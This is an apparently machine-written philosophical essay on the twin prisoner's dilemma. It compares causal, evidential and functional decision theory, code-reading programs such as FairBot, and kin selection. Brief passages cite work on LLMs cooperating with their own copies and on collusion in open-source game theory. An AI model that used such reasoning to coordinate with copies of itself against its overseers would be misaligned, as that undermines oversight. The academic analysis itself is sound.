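# Whether cooperating with copies of oneself requires an explicit model of the correlation

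## The twin prisoner's dilemma and two routes to cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of oneself. The two play once, in separate rooms, and cannot communicate. Robert Nozick described the case in 1969, and philosophers have argued about it ever since, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice as the original, even though the original cannot influence it.

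Most of that argument is about what a twin ought to choose. A narrower question is how a cooperating twin comes to cooperate. One agent may notice that its partner is a copy, work out what follows, and cooperate for that reason. Another may cooperate because a training process rewarded cooperation among copies, and may contain nothing that represents the partner as a copy. Their play can look identical, but it is much less obvious whether the second agent responds to the correlation between the two choices or just benefits from it.

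A single table of payoffs is enough to work through the whole problem. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 so that its partner receives 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1 overall, while a lone cooperator loses 1. The agent cares only about its own payoff, so it has no reason to cooperate out of fondness for its copy.

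### Lewis, Hofstadter and the case for each move

David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that this game is a form of Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a thousand dollars in one box and may take it or leave it. A second, closed box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. The agent gets the closed box either way, and its contents are already fixed. The agent must decide whether to take the thousand as well.

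Lewis stripped this story down. The prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody need actually make one. All the puzzle requires is that the million lies beyond the agent's causal reach and goes with the outcome of some process that could serve to predict the agent. Simulation is such a process: put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. And the replica nearest to hand, for a prisoner, is the other prisoner. In the table above, the 1 that an agent keeps by defecting plays the part of the thousand, and the 2 that may arrive from the partner plays the part of the million. Each player faces this problem about the other, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. (Not everyone accepts the equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Hurley and Bermúdez as holding that the puzzles differ significantly.)

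Lewis would defect, even against a partner certain to choose as he did. The agent's choice does not affect whether the partner gives, and defecting leaves the agent 1 better off either way.

Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite side in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do in a symmetric game, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Such players will either all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, "superrational".

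Hofstadter also tested this by writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single move, to be played against all nineteen others for real money. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, but some of the six cooperated without using his argument. One flipped a coin, another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Hofstadter complained that they had cooperated "for the wrong reasons". Similarly, human twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody seems to suggest that they do so by reasoning about replicas.

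### Three decision theories on one table

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the partner's move. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 2p − 1 and defecting has an expected value of 2p. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so two twins who both use CDT defect and get 0 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* accepts that a twin's cooperation is good evidence of the partner's cooperation, but still judges it "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but does not cause the partner to cooperate.

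Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance it would expect the best outcome. Here the probability of the partner's move may differ from one row of the table to the other. Write a for the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and b for the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent defects. Then:

- cooperating is worth a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1;
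- defecting is worth b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b.

Cooperating is better when 2a − 1 > 2b, or equivalently when 2r > 1, where r = a − b.

The condition is often easier to think about in terms of how reliably the partner matches the agent. Suppose the partner makes the same move as the agent with probability q, whichever move that is. Then a is q, b is 1 − q, and r is 2q − 1, so the condition becomes q > 3/4. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. At q = 0.7, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 0.6, so with the payoffs in this table the agent does better by defecting, even though the partner is a fairly good copy.

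That threshold is high because the gift is only twice the payment. Lewis calculated the threshold for his own payoffs, a thousand dollars and a million, and found that a replica need only be right with probability 0.5005, barely better than chance. So how alike two agents must be for the theories to disagree depends on the payoffs as much as on the agents.

The formula also shows that a partner's general tendency to cooperate does not matter to EDT. If a partner cooperates 95 times in 100 whatever the agent does, then a and b are both 0.95, r is 0, and an agent using EDT defects and expects 1.9. An agent using EDT cooperates only because of the difference its own choice makes to its expectations about the partner. The value of r depends on the agent's own degrees of belief, which may be wrong. An agent that has no idea its partner is a copy may put r near zero even though their moves agree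 every time.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most recent of the three. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Against an exact copy, if the procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 1; if it outputs "defect", both defect and the agent gets 0. So the agent cooperates. Formally, the procedure's output is a variable that the agent sets in its model of the world.

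The same reasoning applies when the agent is unsure whether its partner is a copy. Suppose the partner runs the agent's procedure with probability s and otherwise acts independently of it. Switching the procedure's output from "defect" to "cooperate" subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff and raises the chance of receiving 2 by s, so FDT favours cooperation when 2s exceeds 1. This is the evidential condition with s in place of r. If the shared procedure is the only link between the two moves, s equals r and the two theories agree.

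### Causal influence, correlation and logical dependence

They come apart when something else links the moves, and three relations need separating here.

Causal influence is the simplest route to cooperation. If the partner saw the agent's choice before responding, that choice would affect the partner's, but the twin prisoner's dilemma rules this out.

Correlation is a statistical relationship between two agents' choices, whatever its source. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, we have more reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Causal influence usually produces correlation, but so do shared histories, common inherited traits and coincidence.

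Logical dependence holds between two choices when both are outputs of the same or a similar computation and neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads 7336 off one of them can be nearly certain of what the other displays. Now suppose that the two calculators also happen to be pink. The colours agree just as the sums do, but had one owner bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink. Had the sum come to something else, both displays would differ. (Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation "subjunctive dependence" and count causal dependence as a special case of it. The narrower sense is the useful one for twins, who have no causal contact.)

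The difference affects what the theories recommend. Suppose the partner is a cousin who makes decisions quite differently, but a trait that runs in the family inclines its carriers to cooperate. Cooperating would then be evidence that the agent has the trait, and so that the cousin has it and will cooperate too, and r might well exceed one half. An agent applying EDT in its simple form therefore cooperates, while an agent using FDT defects, because the cousin's move would be the same whatever the agent's procedure produced. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) makes the general complaint that EDT counts spurious correlations and CDT ignores some that it should count.

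Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed its own inclination learns nothing further about the trait by acting on it. Real cases also may not divide cleanly. A family temperament may be part of how the family makes decisions, in which case the cousin would be an imperfect copy of the agent.

### Three toy agents

All of this describes what an agent should do if it reasons. Comparing three very simple agents that all cooperate with their copies helps show what reasoning adds.

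The *calculating agent* receives a description of the game and of its partner. It estimates a and b, subtracts to get r, checks whether 2r exceeds 1, and acts accordingly. Its behaviour changes with the payoffs. If the gift rises from 2 to 4 while the payment stays at 1, the condition becomes 4r > 1, and a partner who matches with probability 0.7, too unreliable before, is now worth cooperating with. This agent has an **explicit model of dependence**, meaning an internal state that represents the connection between its choice and another's, and that it uses in deliberation. The state need not be the number r. An agent that stored the fact "my partner runs my procedure" and reasoned from it as FDT does would also have an explicit model.

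Both halves of the definition are needed, as Scott Buresh's reasoning shows. Buresh, a friend of Hofstadter's, assumed that everybody else went through the same mental process as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, worked out his best move against them, and defected. His forecast was fairly accurate, since six of the twenty cooperated. But he treated it as fixed, using the likeness to predict the others' choices and not to compare his own two options. A CDT agent that knows it faces a copy does the same.

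The *score-reading agent* does no such calculation. It takes a similarity score between 0 and 1 as its only input and cooperates if the score is above 0.75. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies policies of almost exactly this form, which cooperate when their observed difference from the opposing policy is at or below a cutoff. In the paper's set-up, two principals each choose a policy to play on their behalf. If a principal lowers the cutoff to defect a little more often, the policy also becomes less like its opponent, and the opponent then defects more. This gives the principal a reason not to lower the cutoff, but the policy itself only compares the difference with the cutoff.

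With the payoffs in the table above and a score that reports the matching probability q, the score-reading agent makes the same moves as the calculating agent. If the gift is raised to 4, then at a score of 0.7 the calculating agent cooperates while the score-reading agent still defects, because its cutoff has not changed. The agents also differ if the score changes its meaning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a game whose payoffs are those of the table with 1 added to each. Its formal model defines similarity as the chance that the partner would switch moves if the agent did, and otherwise the partner would keep its move. Cooperation becomes worthwhile at a similarity of 0.5, so a score of 0.6 in that sense favours cooperating. A score of 0.6 in the sense of matching probability favours defecting, since r is then only 0.2. The calculating agent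 can adjust if it is told which sense applies, but the score-reading agent has no way to use that information.

The score is a borderline case of an explicit model. It is a state inside the agent, it rises and falls with the correlation between the choices when it is accurate, and the agent's action depends on it. But the agent would run just as before if the score were replaced with any other number above 0.75, such as the outdoor temperature.

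The *habitual agent* lacks even the score. It was trained through self-play, in many games against copies of itself, and training reinforced the policies that earned more. Against a copy, a policy of cooperating earns 1 and a policy of defecting earns 0, so training selected cooperation. The agent now cooperates in any game that looks like its training games. This is **trained-in cooperation**, meaning cooperation with copies that training selected and that the agent carries out without consulting any state that represents the correlation. In a familiar-looking game against a program that always defects, the habitual agent will pay its 1 and get nothing back. The calculating agent, told the same facts about that program, would set r to 0 and keep its money.

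Against their own copies, though, all three agents cooperate and earn 1. The habitual agent's move is tied to its copy's just as strongly as the other agents' moves are to their copies', because its copy runs the same network on the same input and so gives the same output. Logical dependence does not require the shared computation to be intelligent. Lewis made a related point in a footnote, that partners may be alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

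All three agents gain from the dependence between their own moves and their partners' moves. The calculating agent acts on that dependence, if any agent can. The habitual agent cooperates because its partners in training were copies, but it does not check whether its current partner is one and would make the same move against an unrelated partner. If training had always paired it with unrelated partners whose moves did not vary with its own, defecting would have scored 1 more in every game, and training would have produced a defector.

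## The view that the agent must model the dependence

The strictest view is that an agent acts on the dependence between its choice and another's only if it explicitly models that dependence. On this view, the habitual agent does not act on the dependence at all. It benefits from cooperating because its partner is a copy, but nothing inside it represents that fact, so the fact cannot be its reason for cooperating. The best support for this view comes from the theories that recommend cooperating with a twin. FDT and EDT both reach that recommendation by a calculation that requires a model of the dependence, which the habitual agent lacks.

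### What functional decision theory computes

Yudkowsky and Soares present CDT, EDT and FDT as three versions of one procedure. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each available action, it alters the model to represent how things would be if it took that action, which they call a hypothetical. It then calculates the expected value of each hypothetical and takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest value. The theories differ only in what the model must contain and how the agent alters it.

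An agent using CDT needs a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate cooperating, it sets the node for its own action to "cooperate", follows the arrows outward, recalculates whatever they reach, and leaves everything else alone. An agent using FDT performs the same operation on a different node. Its graph has a node F for the output of its own decision function, given the inputs it has now, and arrows run from F to everything that depends on that output. In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a that maximises

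E[ V | do(F = a) ],

where V is the agent's payoff and "do" is the operation of setting a node and following the arrows.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, F has arrows to the agent's move and the twin's move. Setting F changes both moves together, so the agent cooperates. If we delete the arrow from F to the twin's move, the twin is equally likely to cooperate however the agent supposes F is set, and the agent defects, as it would under CDT. If we also delete F, the rule can't be applied because the agent has no F to set.

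(The agent does not need to know in advance what F is. The node is a name for a quantity that it has not worked out yet. There is some circularity in a model that contains a node for the procedure that uses the model, but Yudkowsky and Soares point to a standard result in computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows how to build such structures.)

The smoking lesion problem is an imaginary case in which a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same table of probabilities for this problem and Newcomb's problem, changing only the variable names. An EDT agent therefore treats the two alike, leaving the thousand dollars and refraining from smoking. A CDT agent can also reuse its graph, and it takes the thousand and smokes. An FDT agent has to draw a new graph, because the predictor's forecast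 depends on F and the cancer does not. It leaves the thousand and smokes. The correlations are the same in both problems, so the FDT agent treats the problems differently because of the arrow from F to the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a badly confused problem, since a population of EDT agents would never smoke and the correlation would vanish. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, proposes a cleaner variant in which the lesion affects the decision rule a person uses. It argues that FDT should recommend smoking there too, because other people may share the agent's decision function but their decisions make no difference to the agent. In the graph, F has arrows to those people's choices, but no arrows lead from those choices to anything else. A twin's move, by contrast, matters because it is worth 2 to the agent.

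The view requires only that something in the agent represent the dependence that the arrow stands for in the graph. The agent doesn't have to contain the graph itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the world model to be a collection of intuitions or an approximate distribution stored in a neural network, and they compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper.

### What evidential decision theory needs

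EDT requires the conditional probabilities a and b, whose difference is r, though it has no node for a decision function. An agent with only a single forecast of the partner's move has neither probability.

The agent cannot always learn these numbers by watching. Suppose that two copies have played each other a thousand times and cooperated every time. Neither has ever defected, so the record contains no data for estimating b. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) makes a related point in a footnote. If two similar agents make the same decision every time, their decisions are statistically uncorrelated, because neither ever varies. The correlation exists only for someone who is still unsure what the agents will do. To estimate b from a record of unbroken cooperation, an agent needs a belief about why the moves match, for example that the partner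 is a copy.

The agent must also be unsure of its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's observation that an EDT agent with extreme enough expectations about itself can end up doing anything. If the agent is certain that it will cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so b is undefined and the agent cannot make the comparison.

### Acting on a fact and acting in line with it

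Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast acts on the forecast, while someone who takes one every day only acts in line with it when rain is forecast. We can tell the two apart only on days when no rain is forecast, because the second person still takes an umbrella and the first doesn't.

The same test applies to dependence. If an agent cooperates because its partner's choice depends on the same computation as its own, it should stop cooperating when that choice no longer does. Soares and Levinstein give an example from Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the agent has blue eyes and knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. The boxes and money are unchanged, and the predictor may be just as accurate, but an FDT agent now takes both boxes because the predictor's actions don't depend on the agent's decision function. In the twin prisoner's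 dilemma, the equivalent test would be to replace the twin with a machine that plays a recorded move and tell the agent about the change. The calculating agent would defect, while the habitual agent would keep cooperating.

The agent must be told about the dependence, because it acts on what it believes the dependence to be. If the calculating agent mistakes a stranger for its copy, it makes an understandable mistake by cooperating and may lose 1. The habitual agent can lose the same amount to the same stranger, but it hasn't mistaken the stranger for its copy, because it has no belief about who the stranger is. The most intuitive part of the case for this view is probably that anything that acts on a fact ought to be able to get that fact wrong.

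The test also separates two motives that look the same when a twin is the only partner. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that a CDT agent will cooperate with its clone if it cares about the clone. He adds that he would build this kind of agent if he wanted one that would succeed in a world like ours. If the agent values each unit of its partner's payoff at w units of its own, it cooperates when 2w > 1. This is the EDT condition with w in place of r, so an agent with w = 0.9 and an agent with r = 0.9 make the same move at any stakes. Their moves differ when the twin is replaced by a stranger who will receive the gift but whose move is already fixed. The caring agent still cooperates, if it cares about strangers too, while the agent that relied on r stops cooperating.

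It is sometimes hard to say whether the dependence has gone. Oesterheld imagines a game in which each of twenty participants can either send $2 to every other player or keep $5. Before replying, one participant learns from a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting these games that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice now adds almost nothing to what it knows about the others, so under EDT it should defect. Oesterheld points out that it should also defect if it heard that everyone else would cooperate. Yet the participants may be as similar as ever, and if they all hear such predictions, they all defect and do badly. Oesterheld thinks they should have committed beforehand to ignoring the prediction, and favours decision theories under which agents act as if they had. An agent using such a theory keeps cooperating here, but this wouldn't show that it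 was insensitive to the dependence.

Passing the test also does not establish that an agent reasons. The score-reading agent passes because it stops cooperating as soon as its similarity score drops. The test does support the need for some internal state that changes when the dependence changes.

### Programs that read their partner's code

Computer scientists have designed simple agents for the prisoner's dilemma that are useful for checking this view, because we can see exactly what each agent has to establish about its partner before it cooperates. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. This differs somewhat from the twin prisoner's dilemma, because a program can respond to the code it reads, so a player's choice of program can causally affect the partner's move.

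The simplest program, CliqueBot, cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no partner can exploit one. However, CliqueBot checks the text of the code, not its behaviour. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a change as trivial as an added comment makes such a program defect against its own copy. The altered copy still does the same computation on any given input, so CliqueBot is a poor detector of logical dependence.

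*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because each can prove that the other will. This isn't obvious, since each is looking for a proof about the other, but it follows from Löb's theorem. By that theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

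1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If S has a proof, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and S is true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to establish step 2 from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Neither program checks that the other is a copy, and the two may be written in different languages. A program that has to finish must limit the length of the proofs it searches. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough, though in *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what many pairs of length-limited programs do. For the pairs it leaves open, the outcome depends on whether the formal system can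 prove, within the limit, that a false sentence has no short proof.

Other programs simulate the partner instead of proving things about it. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the partner's response to itself and copies the move. The occasional cooperation without simulation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that this works on partners too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks, and that it responds identically to programs that behave identically. With three or more players the simple version fails, because each simulation tends to start more than one new simulation. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which sets a common limit on how deep the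 simulations go.

Cooperating with the ε-grounded FairBot raises the chance that it cooperates by 1 − ε. With the payoffs used for the twins, a player who submits a program against it therefore does better by cooperating when 2(1 − ε) > 1, that is, when ε < 1/2. This is the same condition as 2r > 1, with r = 1 − ε, but here only the opposing player has reason to calculate it, and the bot cooperates without doing so.

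The same is true of FairBot. Both programs forecast the partner's move and match it. Like Buresh, they treat the forecast as fixed, so they also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, where r is 0 and defecting would earn 1 more. Two further programs come closer to representing dependence. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", which looks for a proof of that implication. PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, looks for proofs that the partner will cooperate with it and that the partner would defect against a program that always defects.

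| Program | What it establishes before cooperating | Own copy with a comment added | Partner that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The partner's code is identical to its own | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | A proof that the partner cooperates with it | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| ε-grounded FairBot | The partner cooperates when simulated (skipped with probability ε) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
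| CIMCIC | A proof that its own cooperation implies the partner's | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Proofs that the partner cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector | Cooperates | Defects |

CIMCIC seems to have the dependence written into it, but it covers only half of the comparison. In EDT's terms, it checks that a is 1 but does not check b. If the partner cooperates whatever happens, "if I cooperate, the partner cooperates" is trivially true, so CIMCIC cooperates even though it gains nothing by doing so. PrudentBot's second proof gives it a rough substitute for b. It needs one because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, among programs that act on what they can prove about their partners, one that considers only the partner's move towards itself cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against a constant cooperator. Once the program can prove that FairBot will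 cooperate with it, it cannot distinguish the two partners. So even a perfect forecast of the partner's move does not tell the agent what the partner would have done otherwise, which it needs to know. I take this to be the strongest formal result in the view's favour.

Other results indicate that an agent can cooperate with copies, and with quite a few partners that aren't copies, without an explicit model of the dependence. Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, for suitable settings of ε and of PrudentBot's standard of proof. Each pairing is an equilibrium, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. The four programs check different facts about the partner, and none of them takes a correlation into account.

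A defender of the view can reply that people who knew the payoffs weighed them before the programs ran and decided that cooperation was worth proving things for. None of the five programs takes the payoffs as input. Suppose the gift falls from 2 to 0.5 while the payment stays at 1, so that two cooperators each end up with −0.5. Two FairBots would still find their proof and cooperate, though each would get 0 if both defected. Barasz and colleagues complain that extending CliqueBot with a list of approved partners would leave the relevant reasoning "outside of the system", and the same complaint applies to reasoning about the payoffs in all five programs. The reply is sound, but it narrows the view considerably, to a claim about agents that must adjust to new partners and new stakes without a designer's help.

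### Is there a fact about running the same algorithm?

If acting on dependence means representing it, there had better be something there to represent. Critics of FDT doubt this on two grounds.

Schwarz questions what it means to suppose a different output at the node F. A decision function is a mathematical object, so if it in fact outputs "cooperate" on some input, the supposition that it outputs "defect" is a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that the twin defects and that it cooperates. Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed, such as whether FDT would still give the same answers in other problems if it gave a different answer in this one.

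Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, and that an agent needs only a narrow range of these suppositions. This answer has merit, since an agent that is still deliberating has not yet settled what it will output. Levine describes a method called logical induction, in which a reasoner with limited computing power assigns something like market prices to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. An agent could use these prices as its degrees of confidence about what a partner's program will do. But logical induction does not by itself determine how the price of one statement should change on the supposition that another, false statement is true.

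Schwarz suggests a way around his own objection. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this problem, which might be true or false, instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood. This works for twins if the agent also believes that its twin is the same kind of agent, but that belief is an explicit model of the dependence. So Schwarz's objection counts against one way of building the model, but the agent still needs one.

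William MacAskill raises a harder problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator computes something different, but if its makers use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill holds that there is no further fact about which it is really doing. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a partner runs the agent's algorithm, and so no fact for the agent to act on.

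An agent facing a twin with a minus sign can work out what to do without deciding whether the twin runs "the same" algorithm. Suppose the partner runs the agent's procedure but inverts the output, so that it defects whenever the agent cooperates and cooperates whenever the agent defects. Setting F to "cooperate" now gives the agent −1, and setting it to "defect" gives it 2, so the agent should defect. To reach this conclusion, the agent needs to know how the partner's physical move varies with F. The payoffs determine which physical differences matter.

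This does not settle which systems should have an arrow from F. MacAskill points out that under a loose enough mapping, many physical processes would count as running the agent's algorithm, perhaps including some part of the US economy. He also describes predictors that run nothing like it, such as one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would presumably treat that link as merely statistical and take both boxes. MacAskill counts this as a failure, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction. Soares and Levinstein also conclude that FDT takes both boxes in their eye-colour case, and they accept that result. Yet they hold that a predictor who looks the agent up in a reliable appointment book depends on the agent's decision function. It is hard to see what general rule would admit the appointment book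 and exclude eye colour. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody has one.

EDT avoids this difficulty because it requires only a conditional credence. Anyone who has watched the two calculators can predict one from the other, however they interpret the minus sign. MacAskill's objection would be serious if the view rested on FDT alone. Since it doesn't, the objection instead gives the view's defenders a reason to state it in terms of what the agent expects. They would then have to accept EDT's verdicts in cases like the smoking lesion or find some other way to avoid them.

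### How alike the partner must be

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments, so it matters how quickly dependence fades as two agents become less alike. Oesterheld's 2017 paper starts with near-copies. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different typeface. These differences do not affect the reasoning behind the choice, so the correlation stays strong. Oesterheld also doubts that strong correlation is limited to near-copies, because agents with very different values and beliefs can make decisions in the same way, but he admits that he can't settle this without an agreed theory. He does not expect correlations between real people to be nearly as strong as in the thought experiments.

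How strong the correlations must be depends on the number of partners. With one partner and the payoffs used for the twins, r must exceed 0.5. In the twenty-player game, cooperating costs the agent $5 and raises the expected number of other cooperators by 19r, each worth $2 to the agent. Cooperating therefore pays when 38r > 5, or when r is above about 0.13. Oesterheld is interested in vast numbers of agents spread across the universe. If r were 0.01 with each of a billion agents, cooperating would raise the expected number of other cooperators by ten million.

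An agent therefore doesn't need a precise value for r. It only needs to know which side of a threshold r is on, and it can often work that out by asking why it is making its choice. Oesterheld's rule is that if an agent acts only for some reason X, its choice is no evidence about what partners who do not know or care about X will do. He applies this to superrationality itself, saying there is no point in cooperating for Hofstadter's reasons with nineteen people who make fun of those reasons. The rule also applies to a player called Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis likes this policy because it favours him, and the same kind of reason leads another player, Dana, to a policy that exempts Dana. So Dennis's choice is evidence that other people will make exceptions for themselves.

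Oddly, the rule can lead the calculating agent to defect against the habitual agent, even though both cooperate with their own copies. The habitual agent does not cooperate for the calculating agent's reason or a related one, so the calculating agent's choice is not evidence about the habitual agent's. If the calculating agent knows what it is facing, it sets r to 0, defects and collects 2, while the habitual agent cooperates and loses 1.

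## The view that selection can do the work without a model

The second view explains the habitual agent's cooperation the way natural selection explains a bird's wing. The wing suits the density of the air because birds with badly shaped wings left fewer descendants, although nothing in the bird represents that density. Similarly, the correlation between copies' moves determined which policies did well in training, so the surviving policy fits that correlation without representing it. On this view, an explicit model is only one way dependence can guide behaviour. The best support comes from evolutionary biology, which has a well-developed theory of cooperation among creatures that do not calculate.

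### When like meets like

In some aphid species, a single female causes a plant to grow a hollow gall around her and then reproduces without mating, so the gall fills with her clones. Some of these clones are soldiers that attack insects that come to eat the colony, and many die doing so.

A simplified version of their situation fits the payoff table used for the twins. Suppose that aphids meet in pairs, that helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and its partner with 2 more, and that each aphid inherits its move from its mother and never changes it. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) analyses a model of this kind, with an infinite population of asexual organisms, some altruistic and some selfish.

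If pairs form at random, helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to receive help. Helping then loses by 1 however common it is, just as cooperating did under CDT, so the helpers die out.

Now suppose clones tend to stay together. Let a be the share of helpers among the partners of helpers, and b the share of helpers among the partners of non-helpers. Helpers then average 2a − 1 and non-helpers average 2b. An EDT agent compares the same two quantities in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but uses degrees of belief for a and b instead of frequencies in a population of insects.

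Brian Skyrms drew attention to this connection in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), whose title refers to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the founding text of EDT. Skyrms argued that Jeffrey's formula, which weights outcomes by their probabilities given the act, is the right one for evolution when encounters are correlated. Leonard Savage's older formula uses the same probabilities whichever act one considers. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) explains that Savage's formula gives the right fitness for random pairing, and Jeffrey's gives it for correlated pairing.

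Helping spreads when 2r > 1, where r is again a − b. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, who proposed in the 1960s that a costly social behaviour spreads when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the actor. Okasha and Martens define relatedness as this same difference between two conditional probabilities, so the threshold of 0.5 is the same for an aphid as for an EDT agent facing its twin. (Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish several versions of the rule. One holds in every case, while others need restrictive assumptions. The version here assumes that the cost and benefit of helping do not depend on what the partner does.)

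Suppose, for example, that each aphid meets a clone-mate with probability 0.6 and otherwise meets a random member of the population, 10% of which helps. Then a is 0.64 and b is 0.04, so helpers average 0.28 and non-helpers 0.08. If every aphid also has one offspring regardless, the share of helpers rises from 10% to about 11.6% in one generation and keeps rising until every aphid helps. If the chance of meeting a clone-mate, r, is only 0.4, helpers disappear, however common they were at the start. Full siblings, whose relatedness biologists traditionally put at one half, are exactly at the threshold.

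This derivation does not depend on why similar individuals meet. Hamilton wrote, in a passage that Skyrms quotes, that "it makes no difference" whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because the gene that makes them helpful also affects their choice of habitat. In an example from the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, an individual's neighbours belong to a different species, and its fitness still rises with the correlation between its own helpfulness and theirs. The two species need not share any decision procedure, so under FDT the individual would have no reason to help. Selection still favours helpers, which makes selection more like the simple form of EDT.

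### Do the organisms look causal or evidential?

Biologists do this arithmetic in two ways, which resemble different decision theories. The calculation above uses the direct-fitness approach, which counts what each aphid receives, including help from its partner. Hamilton preferred the *inclusive fitness* approach, which counts what each aphid causes. As Frank (2013) describes it, this approach assigns to the actor every change in reproduction that its behaviour brings about. Changes in the recipient's reproduction are multiplied by relatedness, r. With r at 0.6, an aphid that helps loses 1 of its own offspring and gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 through its partner, for a net gain of 0.2. The direct-fitness calculation gave the same difference, 0.28 against 0.08.

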